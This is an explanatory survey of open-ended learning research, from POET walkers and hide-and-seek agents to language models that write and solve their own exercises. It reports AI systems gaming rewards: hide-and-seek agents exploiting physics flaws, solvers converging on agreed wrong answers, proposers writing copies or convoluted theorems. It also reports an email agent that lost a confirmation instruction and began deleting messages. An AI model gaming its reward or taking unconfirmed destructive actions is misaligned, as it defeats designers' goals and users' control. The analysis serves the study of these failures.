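Regret-based teachers search for levels where the student falls short of what is possible, while teachers from research on *open-endedness* search mainly for new tasks. This research aims to build algorithms that keep producing new and harder problems, along with solutions, for as long as they run, with no final task. The usual model is biological evolution, which produced both leaves that are hard to reach and giraffes that can reach them.

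### POET step by step

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. A walker earns reward for moving forward, with small penalties for tilting and effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230. A short list of numbers describes each course's features, including the roughness of the ground, the widths of the gaps and the heights of the stumps.

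POET keeps up to 20 active courses, each paired with its own walker. It starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats five operations, some of them only at set intervals:

1. **Mutate.** A course can have offspring once its walker scores at least 200 on it. POET makes 512 copies of such courses and randomly changes some of their numbers.
2. **Filter.** Each new course inherits a copy of its parent's walker. POET discards the course unless this walker scores between 50 and 300.
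3. **Rank by novelty.** A course's novelty is the average distance between its numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present. The most novel courses enter first, provided they still pass the filter after POET has tried all the other walkers on them. The oldest courses leave to make room.
4. **Optimize.** POET creates 512 slightly altered versions of each walker's network, scores them on the walker's own course, and moves the network toward the alterations that did well. This method is called *evolution strategies*.
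5. **Transfer.** POET tries every walker on every other course, both unchanged and after one optimization step. If the best of them beats the resident walker, a copy replaces it.

One passage in the paper has the lowest-scoring courses entering first, but the pseudocode ranks them by novelty, as in these invented examples:

| New course | Inherited walker's score | Novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
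| Flat ground with tiny bumps | 310 | 0.2 | Rejected as too easy |
| Low stumps | 180 | 0.5 | Enters second |
| Stumps and gaps | 90 | 1.4 | Enters first |
| Enormous gaps | 20 | 3.0 | Rejected as too hard |

Transfers sometimes helped in ways that would have been hard to plan. One walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. POET then created a variant of its course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

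### Could walkers learn the same courses directly?

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on each of five courses that POET had solved, using the same optimizer. The best score on any course was 39.6, far below 230. The walkers typically moved forward and then stopped in front of a hard obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

The team then tried a hand-built curriculum. It began on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings a small step toward those of the target course each time the walker scored 200. The team graded target courses by how many of three thresholds they met: 1.2 times the stump height, 2 times the gap width and 4.5 times the roughness in a standard version of the task. Walkers trained with the curriculum often solved courses that met one threshold but fell well short on those that met two or three.

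A third control ran POET without transfers. It never solved a course that met all three thresholds, whereas the full version did in each of its three runs. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because it changes only one factor.

The other two comparisons favor POET. The targets came from courses POET had already solved, so POET could not fail on them. The curriculum got as many optimization steps as POET used along the line of courses that led to the target, but this count left out the steps POET used on other courses at the same time. Nobody knows in advance which line will succeed, so in practice a designer has to run all of them. Each full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand.

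### Enhanced POET and its count of solved courses

The original system had only a few obstacle types, each with a maximum size, so it eventually ran out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of numbers that described each course with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the landscapes can keep getting more complex.

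There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two such landscapes. The new version therefore compares how they rank the walkers. It scores all current and past walkers on each course, limits extremely low and high scores, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. With three walkers, the ranks might look like this:

| Course | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
|---|---|---|---|
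| Flat ground | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| High stumps | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The distance between the flat ground and the slope is zero, even though they look different. The distance between the flat ground and the stumps is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. Walker C might keep one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

On the original type of course, this measure produced the same variety and difficulty as the hand-designed one. It needed 82% more optimization steps, but it requires no knowledge of the domain. Separately, a stricter rule for transfers reduced computation by about 20%.

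The team repeated the control experiments on 15 courses taken from the early, middle and late stages of five runs. This time the curriculum started with flat ground and gradually raised it to the course's final shape. Direct training and the curriculum each solved some of the early courses but none of the late ones, even with a second, widely used optimizer.

The paper measures whether a run keeps innovating with ANNECS, the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*. A course counts if it passes the difficulty filter when tested against all walkers so far, including retired ones, and POET later solves it. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's was still rising at 60,000, though it had slowed somewhat after 30,000.

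Because the count includes retired walkers, POET can't raise it by returning to courses that an earlier walker found easy, or by creating impossible ones. But the count doesn't measure whether a course is useful. If a designer wanted a robot that climbs stairs, an endless supply of strange hillsides would still raise it. It is also weak evidence of general skill, since the walkers tended to specialize in their own courses. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown in their count to harder courses taking longer to solve, but running out of new kinds of courses would look similar. Their comparison also changed the course generator, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each, although the team mainly blames the old generator for the plateau.

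### Hide-and-seek: strategies and physics flaws

Competing agents can also create new problems for each other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders got 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The hiders also had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Nothing rewarded the agents for touching objects, but they learned to use them in a series of strategies:

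| New strategy | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Start of training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
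| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

The team had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy. OpenAI says in its blog post on the experiment that it did not know the environment supported some of these behaviors. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the forts but not the box riding, which they called "box surfing".

Surfing worked because the simulation let agents push themselves in any direction even when they were not on the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it could move the box along with itself. Packt Hub lists other exploits. Some hiders abused the contact physics to remove the ramps from the arena, and some seekers ran at a ramp against a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. Before the team penalized leaving the play area, hiders occasionally grabbed a box and ran away with it endlessly.

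Exploiting these flaws earned the reward, though nobody had set that as a goal. By the definitions in the first section, running away endlessly is a clear case of reward exploitation. Surfing is less clear, because the seekers were still finding hiders, as the designers wanted, but by an unforeseen method. Neither case shows any sign that the agents had acquired a different goal. Competition probably made the search for flaws more thorough, because each successful defense removed an easier way to win. Surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after the hiders learned to lock the ramps, so a much shorter run would have missed it.

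The skills transferred poorly to other tasks. Baker and colleagues tested the agents on five tasks involving memory, counting and construction. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did only slightly better than two baselines on three of the five. They had built shelters in the game, yet they learned a separate shelter-building task a little more slowly than untrained agents.

*AgentGarten* (2026) revisited the game with one hider, one seeker and a pretrained model that observes the world only through images from a neural network. The agents review what happened and revise written playbooks, and they reached similar milestones in tool use much faster. Pretraining provides a lot of information about ramps and boxes, and the training data may have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, so the result is weaker evidence that competition alone produces such strategies.

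### Generating the goals as well

POET and hide-and-seek each used a single fixed reward. DeepMind's XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), also varied the goals. Each task combined a generated 3D world, other players and a goal built from simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. A filter selected tasks of suitable difficulty, and the system adjusted the filter's settings during training. The final agents had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

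AdA, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), used a later version of XLand with hidden rules, such as which objects combine to make a new one. The agent had to work out these rules over several attempts, using its memory while its network weights stayed fixed. In both systems, researchers wrote the grammar that generates goals, and a program can check exactly whether the agent has achieved one. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes both environments as narrow.

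OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune (2025), uses a language model instead of such a grammar to propose new tasks. The model describes each task in words, based on tasks the agent has learned or failed. A model then writes code for the environment and for a test of success. Before training, a model also judges whether the task is interestingly different from similar ones in the archive. This check helps because numerical measures of novelty can count a trivial change, such as moving a stump slightly, as new.

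But the judge model is only a proxy for human interest. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) warn that such models may not match human values, and may favor tasks that are new but uninformative or repetitive. The worry is reasonable, though they don't test it.

### Self-set tasks in generated worlds

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent, built on the language model Gemini, that plays 3D games from screen images, using a keyboard and mouse. Two other Gemini models help it improve in unfamiliar games. One sets a task based on the current situation, and the other scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts.

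The team tested this method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on before. The agent at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually succeeded on all of them. Its average score passed that of experienced human players. The team also tried the method in worlds generated by Genie 3, a *world model*, or neural network that produces the next view of an environment in response to each action. The agent practised in urban scenes, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised.

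In these tests, the same model scored the agent's practice and its final performance, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model rewards. The scoring rubric also covers whether the agent avoids unnecessary actions, and the team calibrated it on only a small set of human preferences. Another result is harder to attribute to the scoring. After practising tasks set by Gemini, the agent followed human instructions through ASKA's early stages and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original agent.

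The team instructed the task setter to focus on skills useful for progress in the game, such as gathering and crafting. This kept the tasks from being completely open-ended and gave the designers a simple way to limit task drift. The setter could also use evaluation results to focus on weak skills.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tests a more self-contained version in Game Boy games with the open model Gemma-4-31B. The agent looks at the screen, suggests tasks, attempts them and judges its own success. Attempts it judges successful become training data, so if it mistakes a failure for a success, it trains on that failure as if it were a success.

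World models are also improving. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 with sound, more advanced physics and worlds that Gemini models can steer. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to eligible subscribers in November. Such models greatly expand the supply of environments, but their physics is learned. The hide-and-seek agents found flaws in a hand-written simulator, so agents that train for a long time in a generated world may well find flaws there too.

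### What counts as the intended goal?

When a teacher pursues novelty, the intended goal depends on which parts of the task the designer has fixed:

| System | What selects the tasks | What determines success |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Difficulty, then novelty | A fixed reward for walking forward |
| Hide-and-seek | The opponents' current skill | A fixed test of who can see whom |
| XLand | Difficulty | A generated goal that a program checks |
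| OMNI-EPIC | A model's judgment of interest | Code written by a model |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini, with instructions from the designers | Gemini's score for the video |

In POET, the intended goal of each walker is clear even though nobody chose its course. Novelty affects where the walker practises but not what earns reward. Task drift is harder to define, because the designers had no target courses for the generated ones to drift from. Wang and colleagues suggested extending POET to generate the reward function along with the course. OMNI-EPIC does something similar, so an agent can do exactly what its generated task requires and still do something the designers would not want.

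In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three levels. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes to get, including safety. The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm selects for. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, designers try to translate the ideal objective directly into explicit incentives. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives are often only a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something valuable, so the levels have more room to diverge.

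A novelty-seeking teacher also lacks the guarantee against goal misgeneralization that an ideal regret-based teacher provides. POET's difficulty filter has the same weakness as choosing levels by learnability. If every agent in the coin game ran past a coin that a mutation had moved, the filter would discard the level as too hard. The rank-based novelty measure wouldn't help, because all the agents would score alike on the level. If a few agents went for the coin, the agents would rank differently on the level, which could then count as novel, so a varied population offers some protection. The POET experiments don't test this, since every walker had the same simple reward for moving forward.

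### The debate over open-ended search

Supporters of open-endedness argue that the steps toward a distant achievement often don't resemble it. *Enhanced POET* cites microwave ovens, which came from radar research, and computers, which depended on vacuum tubes that scientists had invented for other purposes. A teacher that kept only tasks resembling the target would discard such steps. But these examples leave out all the unrelated research that led nowhere. The control experiments are better evidence, at least for walking, because the same optimizer failed on late courses by itself but solved them as part of POET.

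Ecoffet and colleagues, two of whom also helped develop POET, add that it can be good for agents to depart from the incentives that produced them. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet humans use birth control and care about justice and creativity. Much of what people value would disappear if they tried only to maximize reproduction. This challenges the idea that an agent's goals should always match its training signal. But AI designers are in evolution's position in this analogy, and they would have no assurance of liking what their agents came to value. Ecoffet and colleagues themselves note that highly capable systems could pursue trivial or disastrous goals.

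Sheth and colleagues make a more formal case for caution. Let M_t be what an observer has learned by time t, A_t what the system produces at time t, and L the observer's prediction error. Their definition of open-endedness, which they adapt from earlier work, has two conditions:

- *Novelty:* for any future time t′, there is a later time t* at which E[L(M_t, A_t*)] > E[L(M_t, A_t′)]. An observer who stops learning will always encounter something harder to predict.
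- *Learnability:* for t < t′ < t*, E[L(M_t′, A_t*)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)]. An observer who keeps watching makes better predictions.

They conclude that a safety check at one time may not cover what the system produces later. This is a good argument against one-time certification, but unpredictability alone does not imply harm. For example, a simulated walker can surprise its designers indefinitely without being able to hurt anyone. The learnability condition is also somewhat reassuring, because it implies that continued monitoring should improve an overseer's predictions.

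Their practical examples are less direct. In one, an email agent's software shortened its context, which removed an instruction to ask for confirmation, and the agent then began deleting messages. This shows that long-running agents can lose constraints, but a search for novelty did not cause the failure. They also argue that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving two necessarily worsens the third. Their evidence shows only that the three can conflict.

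The two sides partly agree. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* concedes that open-ended agents risk goal misgeneralization and reward exploitation, more so when they act in the real world. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can find weaknesses in other models, and do not want to restrict such research broadly. They suggest keeping exploration close to behavior already known to be safe, limiting how much each new product can differ from the last, and restricting consequential actions while oversight improves.

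They still disagree about how much control a designer can impose without losing the useful surprises. A teacher restricted to familiar behavior might never have produced the stumps that taught POET's crouching walker to stand. Ecoffet and colleagues say it is still unclear whether this conflict can be resolved, and they propose experiments in low-stakes settings. In one, researchers would run a search for a fixed time, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds. How far the copies diverge would show how much the results depend on chance. Another experiment would test how many new behaviors an algorithm can discover without ever crashing into a wall.

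## Long runs in which language models write their own exercises

In SIMA 2, Gemini models both set the tasks and scored the attempts. In programming and formal mathematics, a program can check the answers instead. A language model can therefore write exercises, attempt them and train on the results for as long as the computing budget lasts, without a person writing or marking any problems. The difficulty is keeping the exercises useful over a long run.

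### Absolute Zero: one model writes and solves

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model as both proposer and solver, with Python as the verifier. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply whichever one is missing:

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces that output.
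- In *induction*, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program. Python tests the program on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

A round of deduction has four steps:

1. The model reads a few earlier exercises and writes a new program and input, with an instruction to make them different.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects the exercise if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
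3. The model attempts the exercise several times, and Python compares its answers with the real output.
4. The solver earns 1 for each correct answer, and the proposer earns a reward that depends on the solve rate. Both rewards update the same network.

The team started this loop with one trivial example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

At solve rate p, the proposer earns 1 − p, unless p is 0 or 1, in which case it earns nothing. With eight attempts, this gives:

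| Correct answers | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 0.875 |
| 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

This reward is highest for exercises that the solver only just manages, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. Chance weakens the preference for hard exercises. If the solver's true probability of success is q, the proposer's average reward over eight attempts is (1 − q) − (1 − q)^8, which peaks at about 0.65 when q is 26%. When q is 1/8, the average reward is only 0.53, because the solver fails all eight attempts about a third of the time.

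The team trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model and one specialized in code. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points for the general model (from 27.5 to 38.4) and by 15.2 points for the code model (from 23.9 to 39.1), although every exercise was about programs. Coding scores rose by 3.2 and 5.0 points, respectively.

For comparison, the paper reports that six models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. This comparison favors Absolute Zero, because four of the six started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 and had less room to improve. The two that started from the same code model as Absolute Zero gained about 4 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2. The score of 37.0 also suggests that some of Absolute Zero's gain came from learning to answer questions properly, which models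 also learn from ordinary instruction training. Three of the four models trained on human-written mathematics problems did better in mathematics than either Absolute Zero model.

Training the proposer contributed little. Training the general model only on solving gave an overall average of 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Removing the earlier exercises from the proposer's prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8. However, the proposer still changed when the model was trained only on solving, because it shared a network with the solver.

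### A guide against convoluted theorems

Absolute Zero had no target problems, so its exercises could not drift away from them. Bailey and colleagues gave their system 3,323 target theorems in Lean, a language whose proof checker verifies every step. To get these, they sampled 5,000 statements that software had translated from ordinary mathematics problems and removed those that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove because of translation errors. Three copies of a 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model served as proposer, solver and *guide*.

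For each target that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a related but easier statement. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement. The proposer's reward is

difficulty score × guide score

The difficulty score is 1 − p, but is zero if the solver never proves the statement or if the statement is among the easiest 30% of its batch. The guide score measures how relevant the statement is to its target and how clearly it is written. On a scale from 0 to 1, a messy statement that the solver proves once in eight attempts might get 0.875 × 0.1, or about 0.09, while a clear, relevant one that it proves half the time might get 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45.

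Some of the guide's standards came from the researchers, who read the generated problems during a long trial run, identified flaws and told the guide to give lower scores to problems with those flaws.

They compared several versions of the system by the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. They fitted a curve to each run's progress to estimate where it would level off. These estimates can shift by about 1.1 percentage points depending on which data points the fit includes.

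| Version | Result on the targets |
|---|---|
| Full method | Levels off at an estimated 67.1% |
| No guide | Levels off at an estimated 65.5% |
| Proposer never trained | Worse than no guide, better than ordinary training |
| Proposer sees no targets, and no guide | No better than ordinary training |
| Ordinary training on the targets alone | About 7 points below the full method |

Without the guide, the proposer increasingly wrote conclusions that joined several claims with "or". Their share passed 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the targets' length. The reward probably encouraged this because extra alternatives make a statement harder to prove without requiring any new mathematics. For one target about the side lengths of a figure, the unguided proposer wrote a convoluted set of alternatives. After 195 rounds, the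 guided proposer wrote a version that assumed an order for the lengths, which is a useful step because the full proof has to treat the possible orders separately.

This degeneration did modest harm. The guided version was ahead throughout training, but the two runs are estimated to level off only 1.6 points apart. Even the degenerate proposer was more useful than one that never trained, because the solver soon mastered everything the untrained proposer could write.

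Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. The version without targets produced plenty of exercises of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help the solver prove any more of the theorems the researchers cared about. That version also lacked the guide, but removing the guide alone had done little harm.

The solver can also cause a stall. In another run, the team trained it with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The solver's answers became almost identical across attempts, so most solve rates were 0 or 1. The proposer then earned almost no reward and stopped learning.

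The full method proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training never solved, after eight million attempts. After 6.3 million, it had proved more of the targets than a model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts per target. The small model had practised on those targets throughout the run, so this doesn't mean it is better at mathematics in general.

### Filtering out faulty exercises

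Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but a Python program may have no single correct output. For example, a program that prints a set of words can list them in a different order on each run. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that keeping such programs out of training matters more than the design of the reward.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on deduction exercises and varied three settings:

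- **The filter.** When it was on, an exercise entered training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. When it was off, any readable exercise could enter.
- **The solver's reward.** The solver earned a reward either for matching the real output or for agreeing with its other attempts at the same exercise.
- **The proposer's reward.** This was 1 minus the solve rate, where a correct answer meant matching either the real output or the output that the proposer had claimed.

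They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operators, in which every valid program returns exactly one integer. The table shows accuracy on test questions for the seven configurations they ran.

| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
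| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

The agreement reward can train the solver to give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the correct answer is 9, but ten of the solver's sixteen attempts give 7 and the other six give 9. Each 7 gets a reward of 10/16 and each 9 gets 6/16, so training makes 7 more likely. Once all sixteen attempts give 7, they all get the full reward, so their advantages are zero and training doesn't move the solver back toward 9. In both Python runs that used this reward without a filter, the average reward exceeded true accuracy by almost 1, the largest possible gap, within about 200 steps.

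With the filter on, the same reward raised accuracy to 0.67, although it never used the real output. Presumably the solver's most common answer was right often enough when the exercises were well defined. When an exercise is ambiguous, the most common answer has no such link to the right one, and Pu and colleagues argue that ambiguous exercises are also the easiest to reach agreement on.

A reward based on the real output failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the exercises filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers, so the solver learned nothing useful even from a sound comparison. The two failures can be separated in the tiny language, where programs cannot be ambiguous. There, solvers rewarded for matching the real output stayed close to their starting accuracy, while those with the agreement reward still got worse. Each run was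 tested on 150 questions, so the gains from filtering in this language are only suggestive, but the drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are hard to explain by chance.

By the paper's formula, the proposer received the highest reward for exercises that the solver never got right. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such exercises, but none of the seven configurations tested whether that rule would have helped. The experiments therefore don't show that every reward would fail without a filter.

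The team also made the filter leaky, admitting a fixed share of the faulty programs. They did this in the configuration where neither reward used the real output:

- With 5% admitted, test accuracy hardly changed (0.668, compared with 0.674 for a strict filter). But on the training exercises, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44.
- With 20% admitted, test accuracy was 0.651.
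- With 40% admitted, it was 0.004. A broader test score, which included easier and less related questions, was still slightly above its starting value.

A team that watched only the broader score would have missed the collapse. In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5%. Accuracy kept pace with the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it had fallen to 0.42, compared with 0.67 in the strict run. Oddly, admitting 5% from the start did almost no harm, so results may vary a good deal between runs.

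A strict filter prevented collapse, but late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's exercises entered the training pool. The solver kept learning from stored exercises for a while, then stopped improving.

### Rewarding relevance, and getting copies

If difficulty is a poor guide to usefulness, the proposer could be rewarded for relevance instead. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates an exercise's relevance by comparing the direction in which training on it would move the solver's parameters with the direction in which training on a reference problem would move them. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

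One experiment used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, and the proof of the original served as the reference. Copying is the easiest way to match a reference, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, meaning they shared more than 80% of their vocabulary with the original. In a closer check at round 39, 77.5% were identical to the original apart from names and spacing. With a reward for difficulty alone, near-copies fell below 1%.

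Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor solved this:

reward = cosine × (1 − overlap with the original)

A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 now earns 0.095, while a more original theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 earns 0.3. Near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 on.

After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with the corrected reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The corrected version reached 2,010 with 40% less compute, but each method was run only once. The copying proposer did surprisingly little damage. Over most of the run, its solver was about three targets ahead of the one trained with the difficulty reward, probably because the solver also practised on the targets themselves. Exercises that were novel but not relevant led to worse results than either.

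A second experiment used Absolute Zero's coding exercises. The reference set was 32 human-written mathematics problems that the proposer never saw and so could not copy.

| How the proposer trained | Coding | Mathematics | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before self-play* | 46.6 | 40.5 | |
| Not at all | 55.0 | 48.0 | 1 |
| Difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 | 3 |
| Relevance reward | 58.4 | 50.4 | 3 |

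The difficulty reward beat an untrained proposer in coding but not in mathematics. The 0.3-point difference in mathematics is weak evidence because the untrained proposer was run only once. But Zhao and colleagues also found that training the proposer added little, and in both papers most of the improvement occurred without it. The relevance reward did better in both subjects, but it needs human-written problems with solutions.

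Another method, SOAR, measures usefulness directly. It trains a copy of the solver on each batch of exercises and rewards the proposer for the copy's improvement on reference problems. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, 20 steps of SOAR took more compute than 200 steps of the gradient method, and the model finished below its starting accuracy. The reimplementation differed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is better evidence of how much compute the approach needs than of how well it can work.

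### Why do the exercises stop helping?

Bailey and colleagues blame the proposer's reward, and Pu and colleagues blame the lack of a strict filter. A third explanation is that the model eventually runs out of new things to teach itself. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a model keeps improving only if its exercises contain more *learnable information* in each round. They use the term for patterns that a model of limited size can pick up and reuse.

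One way to estimate how much learnable structure the exercises contain is to train a model on them and add up how much better it predicts each piece of text after training than on first seeing it. Trivial text scores low because the model could already predict it. Random text should also score low because it has no pattern to learn. In a loop modeled on Absolute Zero, the estimated amount fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of growing.

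Liu and colleagues also point to reports that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial programs that return their input. The proposer gets no reward for an exercise that the solver always gets right, so the reward can't fully explain this tendency. Absolute Zero stores every valid exercise, whether or not it earned a reward, and later shows stored exercises to the proposer as examples. This probably contributes, because trivial examples can lead the proposer to write more trivial programs.

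They propose three remedies: carry the solver's improvements over to the proposer and verifier, enlarge the model or give it more thinking time as training goes on, and have the model seek out new material such as documents. Their experiments support the diagnosis, but they did not test the remedies. They also warn that their measure is new and that learnable information isn't necessarily useful for the task.

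According to a related explanation in *OCNR*, performance in some runs rises and then falls because the proposer keeps returning to problems the solver has already practised. To prevent this, the method uses a detector, trained on past exercises, to penalize the proposer for familiar ones. This let models improve for more rounds in experiments on mathematics and coding.

A growing number of solved exercises doesn't show that a model is keeping to its intended goal, because the number can grow even when exercises are chosen without regard to that goal. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) models theorems as points in a network, linking two theorems if every prover considered has nearly the same chance of proving each. It proves that if the network is well connected and training generalizes reliably, the number of provable theorems grows exponentially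 even when the proposer only moves at random between linked theorems.

But those theorems could all be longer and longer sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of something the prover can already prove. If one prover knows six theorems in a single cluster and another knows six spread over two clusters, the second has more new theorems within reach. Their improved proposer favors neighboring theorems that lead to different parts of the network, though they have not tested it on a language model.

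The explanations fit different failures. Faulty exercises explain why accuracy collapsed in Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs, but not why Bailey and colleagues' theorems became convoluted, since Lean could check every one of them. A reward for difficulty alone explains those theorems better, because adding the guide kept them from becoming convoluted. A shortage of new material fits the stagnation that occurred even with a strict filter, and the case where the solver soon exhausted an untrained proposer's exercises. But more material is not enough by itself, because Bailey and colleagues' proposer supplied more solvable exercises without the guide than with it, and the solver still proved fewer targets.

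### What formal verification fixes

Ordinary coding exercises usually rely on a handful of tests, and a wrong program can pass them. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tests with formal verification. The proposer writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must do for every permitted input. The solver writes a program in the language Rust and a proof, and a tool called Verus checks that the program meets the specification. Verus may reject a correct program if it can't confirm the proof, but a program it accepts is certain to meet the specification.

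In each round, the proposer in this system receives a prompt with earlier specifications, labeled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's latest results, and writes a new one at a chosen level. It isn't trained on a reward. This method controls difficulty only roughly, since the solver succeeded on 55% of its attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% of its attempts at those meant to be hard.

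The solver was a model with 3 billion parameters, trained only on verified programs. Starting from 274 specifications, it solved 25.3% of one set of unfamiliar problems on the first attempt, compared with 11.0% when it trained on the starting specifications alone. On a second set, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%. Spreading the new exercises over several rounds also helped. With 1,000 new specifications in total, success on the starting problems was 21.0% after one round and 42.3% after five.

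Training only on correct programs mattered most in Wilf and colleagues' experiments. When they trained on all the solver's programs, including wrong ones, first-attempt success fell by about half on all three problem sets. Always showing the proposer the same examples, rather than varying them, lowered scores by 10.6% on average, and removing the difficulty labels lowered them by 5.6%.

A sound verifier ensures that any program it accepts meets the specification, but not that the specification is worth meeting. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Formal verification therefore keeps the solver from learning wrong answers, but it doesn't stop the exercises from drifting, as they did in Bailey and colleagues' experiment.

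### Drifting exercises and the solver's goals

The clearest evidence of task drift in this research is the form of the exercises. Models rewarded for difficulty wrote convoluted theorems, and models rewarded for relevance wrote copies. In each case, the researchers traced the drift to something missing from the reward and largely stopped it by adding that.

None of these experiments tested whether the drift changed the solver's goals. Bailey and colleagues rewarded their solver for valid proofs throughout, so it was still practising the intended skill on convoluted theorems, though they were poor practice material. The solver proved fewer targets, which means it learned less but isn't evidence that it was pursuing a different goal.

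The solvers that Pu and colleagues rewarded for agreement are a harder case. They did what their reward encouraged rather than what the designers wanted, which is reward exploitation, not goal misgeneralization. Their accuracy also collapsed on two tasks they had not practised, predicting inputs and writing code. They may have lost the ability to answer correctly, or kept it and learned not to use it. Briefly retraining them with a reward for correct answers could help distinguish these possibilities, because a solver that had kept the ability should recover quickly.

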